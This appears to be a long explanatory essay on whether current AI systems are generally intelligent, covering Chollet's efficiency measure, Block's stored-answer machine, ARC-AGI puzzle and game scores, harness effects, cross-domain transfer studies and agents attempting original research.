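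The measure is also hard to apply to language models, because nobody can calculate the shortest solution to a realistic task or work out how much of it a model has already learned from trillions of words, so comparisons with people have to be rougher. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, concludes from recent research that language models are mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalising in reasoning tasks. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test this kind of learning, and the best scores on them have risen steeply.

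In his paper, Chollet also rejects the idea that the mind is merely a collection of special-purpose programs, along with the opposite idea that it begins as a blank slate. He thinks people are born with a few basic assumptions about objects, other agents, small numbers and space, and that these assumptions let them learn so much else. On this view, evolution produced general intelligence by giving people a good starting point for learning, rather than by adding one finished skill after another.

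### A machine made of stored answers

Chollet's measure gives finished programs a score of zero by definition, so it can't settle whether a large enough store of answers would be intelligent in the ordinary sense. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine to test this. Programmers write down every conversation that people could type within an hour, as long as one side's remarks make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge replies, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

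The machine would pass a one-hour Turing test, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man would appear to play brilliantly without needing to understand chess. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

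An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block uses a rough figure of 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, so there are about 10^1500 possible conversations. Storing them as a tree that branches only at the judge's 50 remarks would reduce this to 10^750 branches, but the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence.

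The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), answers that no memorising machine could in fact pass a Turing test, so the example doesn't undermine the test as evidence of intelligence. Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine isn't intelligent, but he thinks this is because of how it uses language, not how it works inside.

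Block and Shieber can both be right, because a complete store of answers wouldn't be intelligent, but no machine could pass a long and varied test using only stored answers. Ten trillion words of training text contain about 5 × 10^11 sentences of 20 words. Even if these were all different and meaningful, they would include only one in 2,000 of Block's possible opening remarks. By the judge's second remark there are 10^30 combinations. Language models that converse sensibly for an hour must therefore work out most of their replies.

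The calculation is less conclusive for short chats, because people tend to open with the same few remarks. Block suggested that a limited stock of conversations, with some tricks for changing the subject, might do as well as many people. Most narrow programs, however, aren't stores of answers. A chess program, for example, calculates moves in positions that nobody foresaw. Block's example therefore rules out a collection of stored answers, but ruling out a collection of programs that calculate their answers requires a separate argument.

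### The claim that general intelligence has already arrived

Philosophers, computer scientists and linguists at the University of California San Diego argue that current language models are already generally intelligent (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). If they are right, at least one of the critics' premises must be false for these models.

They require ability in fields such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning (breadth) and strong performance in each (depth). Erika Johnson, who describes their argument for the university, lists three levels of evidence. The lowest is holding an ordinary conversation well, as in the Turing test. The second is expert performance, which includes winning olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is making revolutionary scientific discoveries,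 which very few people ever do. They think leading models have reached the first two levels, and that no one would ask more of a person.

Much of their case is that a machine shouldn't have to meet requirements that people don't meet. Nobody knows everything or masters every field, and people have false memories. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so they don't think a machine needs a working body. Johnson reports that they also reject instant learning and perfect reliability as commercial demands that nobody makes of individual people.

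Olympiad results are direct evidence about insight. The problems are new each year, and the setters try to choose ones that routine methods won't solve, so contestants often have to restate a problem before solving it. But the goal is always clear, and a marker can check the answer. Models do worse when part of the task is deciding on the goal, as METR found when it asked them to design tests.

Chen and colleagues judge models by the kind of evidence used to judge people, and Chollet's chess example shows the risk in this. An olympiad medal is good evidence that a person can learn many other things, but developers may have given a model far more practice at olympiad problems than any contestant gets. A model's breadth is a reply to part of this objection, because it's much harder to train a model to be skilled in hundreds of fields than in one. But breadth isn't evidence of lasting learning.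 Ordinary adults remember next month what they learned today, while GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. People who consider lasting learning essential to general intelligence can accept all of Chen and colleagues' evidence and still reject their conclusion.

### One program, many programs and one network

The argument's premise about size and number covers three ways of scaling, and it is strongest against enlarging a single narrow program. A faster Deep Blue would examine more chess positions, but it would still have no way to describe anything except chess.

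The argument is nearly as strong against a collection of separate programs. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, defines AGI as a single system that does most or all narrow tasks in a coordinated fashion, which sounds like a collection of narrow programs with a coordinator. Suppose the collection has one program for using tools and another for calculating how pendulums swing. In Maier's room, the tool program would classify the screwdriver as something for turning screws, and nothing would prompt the collection to run the pendulum program. The coordinator would have to recognize that a screwdriver can serve as a pendulum's weight. If it could make such connections in most fields, it would already have much of the ability that the collection was supposed to produce.

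The argument is weakest against one network trained on many tasks. Such a network can form representations that nobody gave it, and it may learn to choose between them. Roitblat could still correctly object that training is only a search for a path through a space that people designed, but that doesn't mean the trained network can solve only path problems.

Evolution is a counterexample. It also searches a space of possibilities, by small changes to genes, and its measure of success is the number of surviving descendants. Evolution has no insight, but it produced people, who have it, so a search of this kind can produce a system with abilities that the search itself lacks. Two other critics of AGI, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, argue that no known mathematics can model the brain. Rapaport makes a related point in reply, that not knowing a method doesn't prove that there isn't one.

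Evolution also took hundreds of millions of years and a huge number of animals, so we cannot infer from it whether companies can afford to get the same result.

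## What experiments on transfer and unfamiliar problems show

If Roitblat is right, a trained system should fail at a new problem that nobody has put into a suitable form for it. Kurzweil's fourth premise suggests instead that a system that keeps gaining abilities should also get better at new tasks. Researchers have tested these expectations by giving models unfamiliar puzzles, and by training them in one subject and testing them in others.

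### The ARC puzzles

The best-known collection of unfamiliar puzzles is ARC-AGI, which Chollet published in 2019 alongside his formula for skill-acquisition efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each grid up to 30 by 30 squares. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to fill every area enclosed by a green line with yellow. No text states the rule, and every puzzle has a different one. Solvers need only basic ideas, such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside.

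The test now has three versions, which the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs it, describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). People need about 30 seconds for a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1 and about five minutes for one from ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of grids, but the solver may have to apply several rules in sequence or infer what symbols mean. For example, a small key in one corner might show which colour to give shapes with one hole and which to give shapes with two.

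ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a square. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. Ten members of the public try each game, and the foundation keeps it only if at least two complete it. To make sure the games differ, the foundation also checks whether one program could solve two of them while being at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs. If so, the games are probably too similar.

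### Scores on the grid puzzles

The program that won the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles. It searched a library of hand-written grid operations for a combination that reproduced the examples. Each operation was a narrow ability and the program tried to combine them, which made it a small-scale example of Kurzweil's fourth premise. As with the General Problem Solver, the number of possible combinations soon became too large to search as solutions got longer.

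According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most approaches scored below 20 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 until 2024. Larger language models alone didn't change this. The ARC Prize Foundation says that even in March 2026, the newest models did poorly on the test if they had to answer without reasoning first or adapting to the puzzle. This counts against the idea that bigger networks and more text are enough.

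Two other methods raised scores. Continuing to train the model on the examples in each new puzzle brought the competition score to 53.5 per cent in 2024. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent by reasoning at length before it answered. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether this score was evidence of intelligence or of a weakness in the test.

The best score by a general-purpose model on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3 per cent in May 2025 to above 90 per cent in July 2026. In the separate ARC Prize competition, the winning score rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in December 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. The winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, says the system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

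These results clearly refute the view that trained systems can only repeat solutions they have seen, because such systems would score near zero on these puzzles. But the results are weaker evidence of general intelligence. Faisal mentions an entry with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.7 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. It is about 900 times smaller than Chinchilla, far too small to hold the knowledge that makes language models broad. So a system can solve many unfamiliar grid puzzles and still be narrow.

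### Training aimed at the test

Developers can prepare a model for a test without seeing the questions. They can have a model write new puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers, and then train it on the correct solutions. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. If these cover the range of possible rules densely enough, almost any test question will be similar to one the model has practiced on.

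The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this has happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. It cites a solution by Google's Gemini 3, which was given the puzzle as grids of numbers, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Gemini's reasoning nevertheless referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which is the code that ARC uses. The model had evidently learned the format from a good deal of ARC material, but the example doesn't show how much of its score came from practice.

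A high score is strong evidence of general ability only if a system without that ability would probably have scored lower. Suppose a good general learner has a 90 per cent chance of scoring above 90 on a test, and a narrow model trained on millions of similar puzzles has a 60 per cent chance. A score above 90 multiplies the odds in favour of general ability by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If the test is so different from the training puzzles that the narrow model's chance falls to 5 per cent, the same score multiplies the odds by 18.

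ARC-AGI-3 was designed to create this second situation. Its 110 private games are harder than the 25 published ones and deliberately different from them. This protects against practice on the published games, but less well against a company that invents thousands of new games of the same general type. Outsiders can't check what a company has trained on.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 rewards players for using few actions. If a typical successful human tester needed *h* actions to complete a level and the model needed *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, with a cap on the reward for using fewer actions than the tester. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the tester gets one per cent. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

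A model that completed just the first level of every such game, as efficiently as a person, would score 6.7 per cent. The best score at the release in March 2026 was 0.5 per cent, so leading models made very little progress. Within six months the best score had risen to 62.7 per cent. In the table, the standard harness is the software ARC Prize uses to compare all companies' models, and the last column gives results with the provider's own memory features. The figures for December come from Faisal.

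| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

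A model could score 62.7 per cent by completing every level with 26 per cent more actions than the human baseline. It could also get nearly the same score by matching people on the first four levels of every five-level game and always failing the last.

The foundation's statement that people can solve all the games doesn't mean that each person can solve all of them. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but the estimate is plausible because the scoring formula is strict. Someone who completed every level with 44 per cent more actions than the baseline would score 48 per cent.

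ARC Prize had predicted that even a model able to finish a game would need far more exploration than a person. It reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that this was wrong. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Models tend either to misunderstand a game completely or, once they have worked out its mechanics, to play about as efficiently as people.

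But efficiency in actions is only part of what Chollet meant by intelligence. His formula also accounts for what a system already knows, and Astra had an enormous amount of training before it played the games. Its best run also cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, compared with about $13 for the human testers.

Astra's notes bear on Roitblat's claim that people always supply the representation. For each game, Astra invented a compact shorthand for the objects, their positions and the planned moves. When ARC Prize let it write code, it wrote a program to find routes in a maze game with guards, added others for combat and moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened on the screen. Nobody had told it that the game contained guards or what it had to do to win.

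Roitblat could reply that the designers had still done some of the work. They drew the world as a grid, limited the player to a few actions and guaranteed that every level had a solution. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and says it doesn't claim Astra is AGI. But people had to supply much less here than for Deep Blue.

### What the harness contributes

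A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. In these games, it shows the model each new grid, passes on the model's moves and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes down. OpenAI found that this harness discarded its models' private reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The provider's version, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the reasoning and summarises the record when it gets too long.

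The harness can greatly change the same model's score. On the public games, OpenAI's two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut its output to about a sixth. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter when its reasoning was switched off. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points higher than its score with the standard harness at maximum reasoning. Apparently a good record of the game helped more than longer thought about each move. The harness may also explain some earlier failures. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize reviewed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed their scores of less than one per cent to recurring errors in reasoning. But when OpenAI examined runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the harness had caused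 much of the confusion.

Critics have taken the gap as a sign that the ability comes from the harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy optimisation of its prompts. That objection would be serious if the Provider Adapter contained hints about the games, but ARC Prize describes it as only managing memory.

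The results are quite different for a harness that does contain hints. Before the release, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around a few of the public games and then tested them on others. In one game, such a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent. In another, the same model stayed at 0. The researchers' strategy helped only where it fit the game, as Roitblat would predict. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, helped on nearly all the private games, so human knowledge of particular games can't easily explain the improvement.

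The 99.9 per cent score is probably the fairer comparison with human players, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago without having to write it down. It is also closer to what customers get, because OpenAI uses the same memory features in its products. The standard score is better for comparing companies and measuring progress. The like-for-like improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, and TNW admits that its early coverage wrongly compared 7.8 with 99.9.

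Outside harnesses can apparently have effects of the same size. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, says Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95 per cent with its harness. This claim needs independent confirmation. If it is correct, models released before Astra could already learn such games, and part of the steep rise in the table reflects better note-taking under the standard harness.

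Neither harness tests lasting learning. The model's connections don't change while it plays, so whatever it works out about one game is lost when the record is deleted.

### Whether practice in one subject helps in others

In 2025 several groups used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to test whether training in mathematics improves other skills. If mental modules are strictly separate, such training should improve only mathematics, but if mathematics teaches general reasoning, it should improve performance almost everywhere.

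Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models on problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and reading tables, using either one subject at a time or a mixture. The models improved easily at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other subjects, but improved substantially at logic, simulation or reading tables only when trained on that same subject. Models trained on the mixture outperformed strong competing models across 17 kinds of task.

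The subjects that gained from practice in other subjects are the ones that language models are trained on most before reinforcement learning starts. Practice in one of them may therefore teach a model to make better use of what it has already learned about the others. Where it has learned little, it has to learn the skill itself. Mathematics and programming may also share more methods with each other than with reading tables.

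The ARC Prize Foundation draws a similar conclusion from its own tests. It says that models reason well only in subjects they know enough about and where a program can check their answers, and that human reasoning doesn't depend on such knowledge. This contrast seems too sharp. Chess masters lose most of their advantage when the pieces are placed at random, and few people reason well about tax law without having studied some.

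Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 publicly available models that excel at mathematics. They compared each model's improvement in mathematics with its improvement in other areas, including science, programming, planning, conversation and following instructions. A model that improved by 20 per cent in mathematics and 5 per cent in other areas, for example, would have carried over about a quarter of its gain. Only some of the models carried their gains over to other areas.

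Training method seems to explain much of this. In a controlled comparison, Huan and colleagues trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. Those that learned by reinforcement generally improved in other subjects too, but those that learned by imitating written solutions often lost some of their general ability. This complicates both sides' arguments, because if the same problems can help or harm a model's other skills, the amount of transfer isn't a fixed property of mathematics or of the model.

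Transfer may also depend on the order of training, the form of the reward and the language of the examples, which *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) examines using mathematics, programming and puzzles. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that earlier transfer studies trained models without tools. This limitation is important because commercial models constantly write and run code, and skill with a tool might transfer more easily than skill with a subject. All these experiments also used models far smaller than the leading ones.

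The results partly support both Amodei and Patel in the dispute about training environments. The benefits of practice spread to other subjects, as Amodei expects, but mostly to ones the model already knows well. A company that wants a model to do an unusual task may still have to build an environment for that task.

### Narrow skills that need broad training

Kurzweil expected narrow systems to come first and general ones to grow out of them. Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, asked instead whether developers can create a strong narrow system without first training a broad one. In experiments on an artificial task, this was sometimes impractical because networks learned certain narrow skills much faster when trained on a wide range of problems than on those skills alone.

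Broad training can act as a curriculum because some skills are made of others, so learning the easy ones prepares a network for the hard ones. Suppose a network sees 100 binary digits and has to say whether the number of 1s among 12 particular digits is odd or even. There are about 10^15 ways to choose 12 digits from 100, and a guess that includes 11 of the right ones is no better than chance, so the network gets no sign that it is close. If it also trains on four easier problems, each asking the same question about a different three of the 12 digits, it can learn each of those fairly quickly, because there are only 161,700 ways to choose three digits. It then only has to combine the four answers to solve the hard problem.

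This adds to the basic quantization model, which treats skills as independent. It supports the idea that complex abilities consist of simpler ones, much as Minsky imagined. But it counts against building each ability separately and then joining the results, because a developer working on the hard problem alone might never solve it. It also makes the advice of Goldfeder and colleagues harder to follow, because the best way to get an excellent specialist may be to train a generalist and then reduce it.

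Michaud and colleagues also had difficulty extracting single skills from large networks by removing the parts that a skill didn't need. Often the skill had no clear location, so they had to use extra training to push it into parts that they could separate. So if modules form inside networks, engineers usually can't remove them cleanly. The part of the study about learning relies on an artificial task, though, and nobody knows how many real skills depend on each other as strongly as the skills in that task.

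### Different horizons for different work

If skills carried over freely between fields, a model that could do an hour of programming should also be able to do roughly an hour of most other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares time horizons in software with those in other fields. In an early version of the comparison, the horizons for software, science questions, mathematics contests and understanding videos were roughly similar, but the horizon for operating a computer through its screen was about 100 times shorter. The software horizon was then about an hour and a half, which would put the computer-use horizon at around a minute.

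Epoch AI reports that people completed about 73 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of simple computer jobs, and typically took 112 seconds per task. The best AI systems of the time completed a little over 40 per cent. Yet the same generation of systems could quickly find information in texts that would take a person days to read.

A factor of 100 is between six and seven doublings, so if horizons in both fields double every four to seven months, computer use trails software by roughly two to four years. Models have improved since these measurements, and companies have worked hard on computer use in particular, so the lag may be shorter now. But METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A forecast for a machine that can do every job therefore has to follow the slowest skill that jobs require, and the well-known software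 trend may be little help in predicting it.

METR also found that time horizons in different fields grow at similar exponential rates. Rising training compute could explain this without transfer by improving many unrelated skills at once, just as it could produce a general factor in test scores.

### Original research

Many research questions have no agreed method for answering them and no program that can mark the answer. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on such questions. They used two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the answers couldn't have been in any training data. Agents got a paper's central question, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer it. The researchers who wrote the paper then judged the agents' work.

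If skill carries over, agents that are excellent at programming should make good progress on research that consists largely of programming. Roitblat and Larson would expect them to run experiments competently but fail to work out which ones would answer the question. The results were much closer to the second prediction. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and a further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results.

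Two papers are a very small sample, and a human researcher given six days to work on somebody else's question might often fail too. The judges had also already reached their own answers, which could have made them less open to a different approach. Still, the results agree with METR's finding that models designed poor tests. According to Faisal, the organisers of the ARC Prize now think that leading models can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them. They are preparing ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, to test whether models can come up with new ideas.

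The ARC-AGI-3 results make it very hard to maintain that trained systems can't solve new problems. A critic can still argue that these systems need somebody to set the problem in a small, well-defined world, but that claim is much weaker than Roitblat's. The experiments also weaken the claim that skill in one area reliably carries over to another, although the transfer studies used small models and larger ones might give different results. Agents that could do all the programming for a research paper made little progress on the question the programs were supposed to answer.
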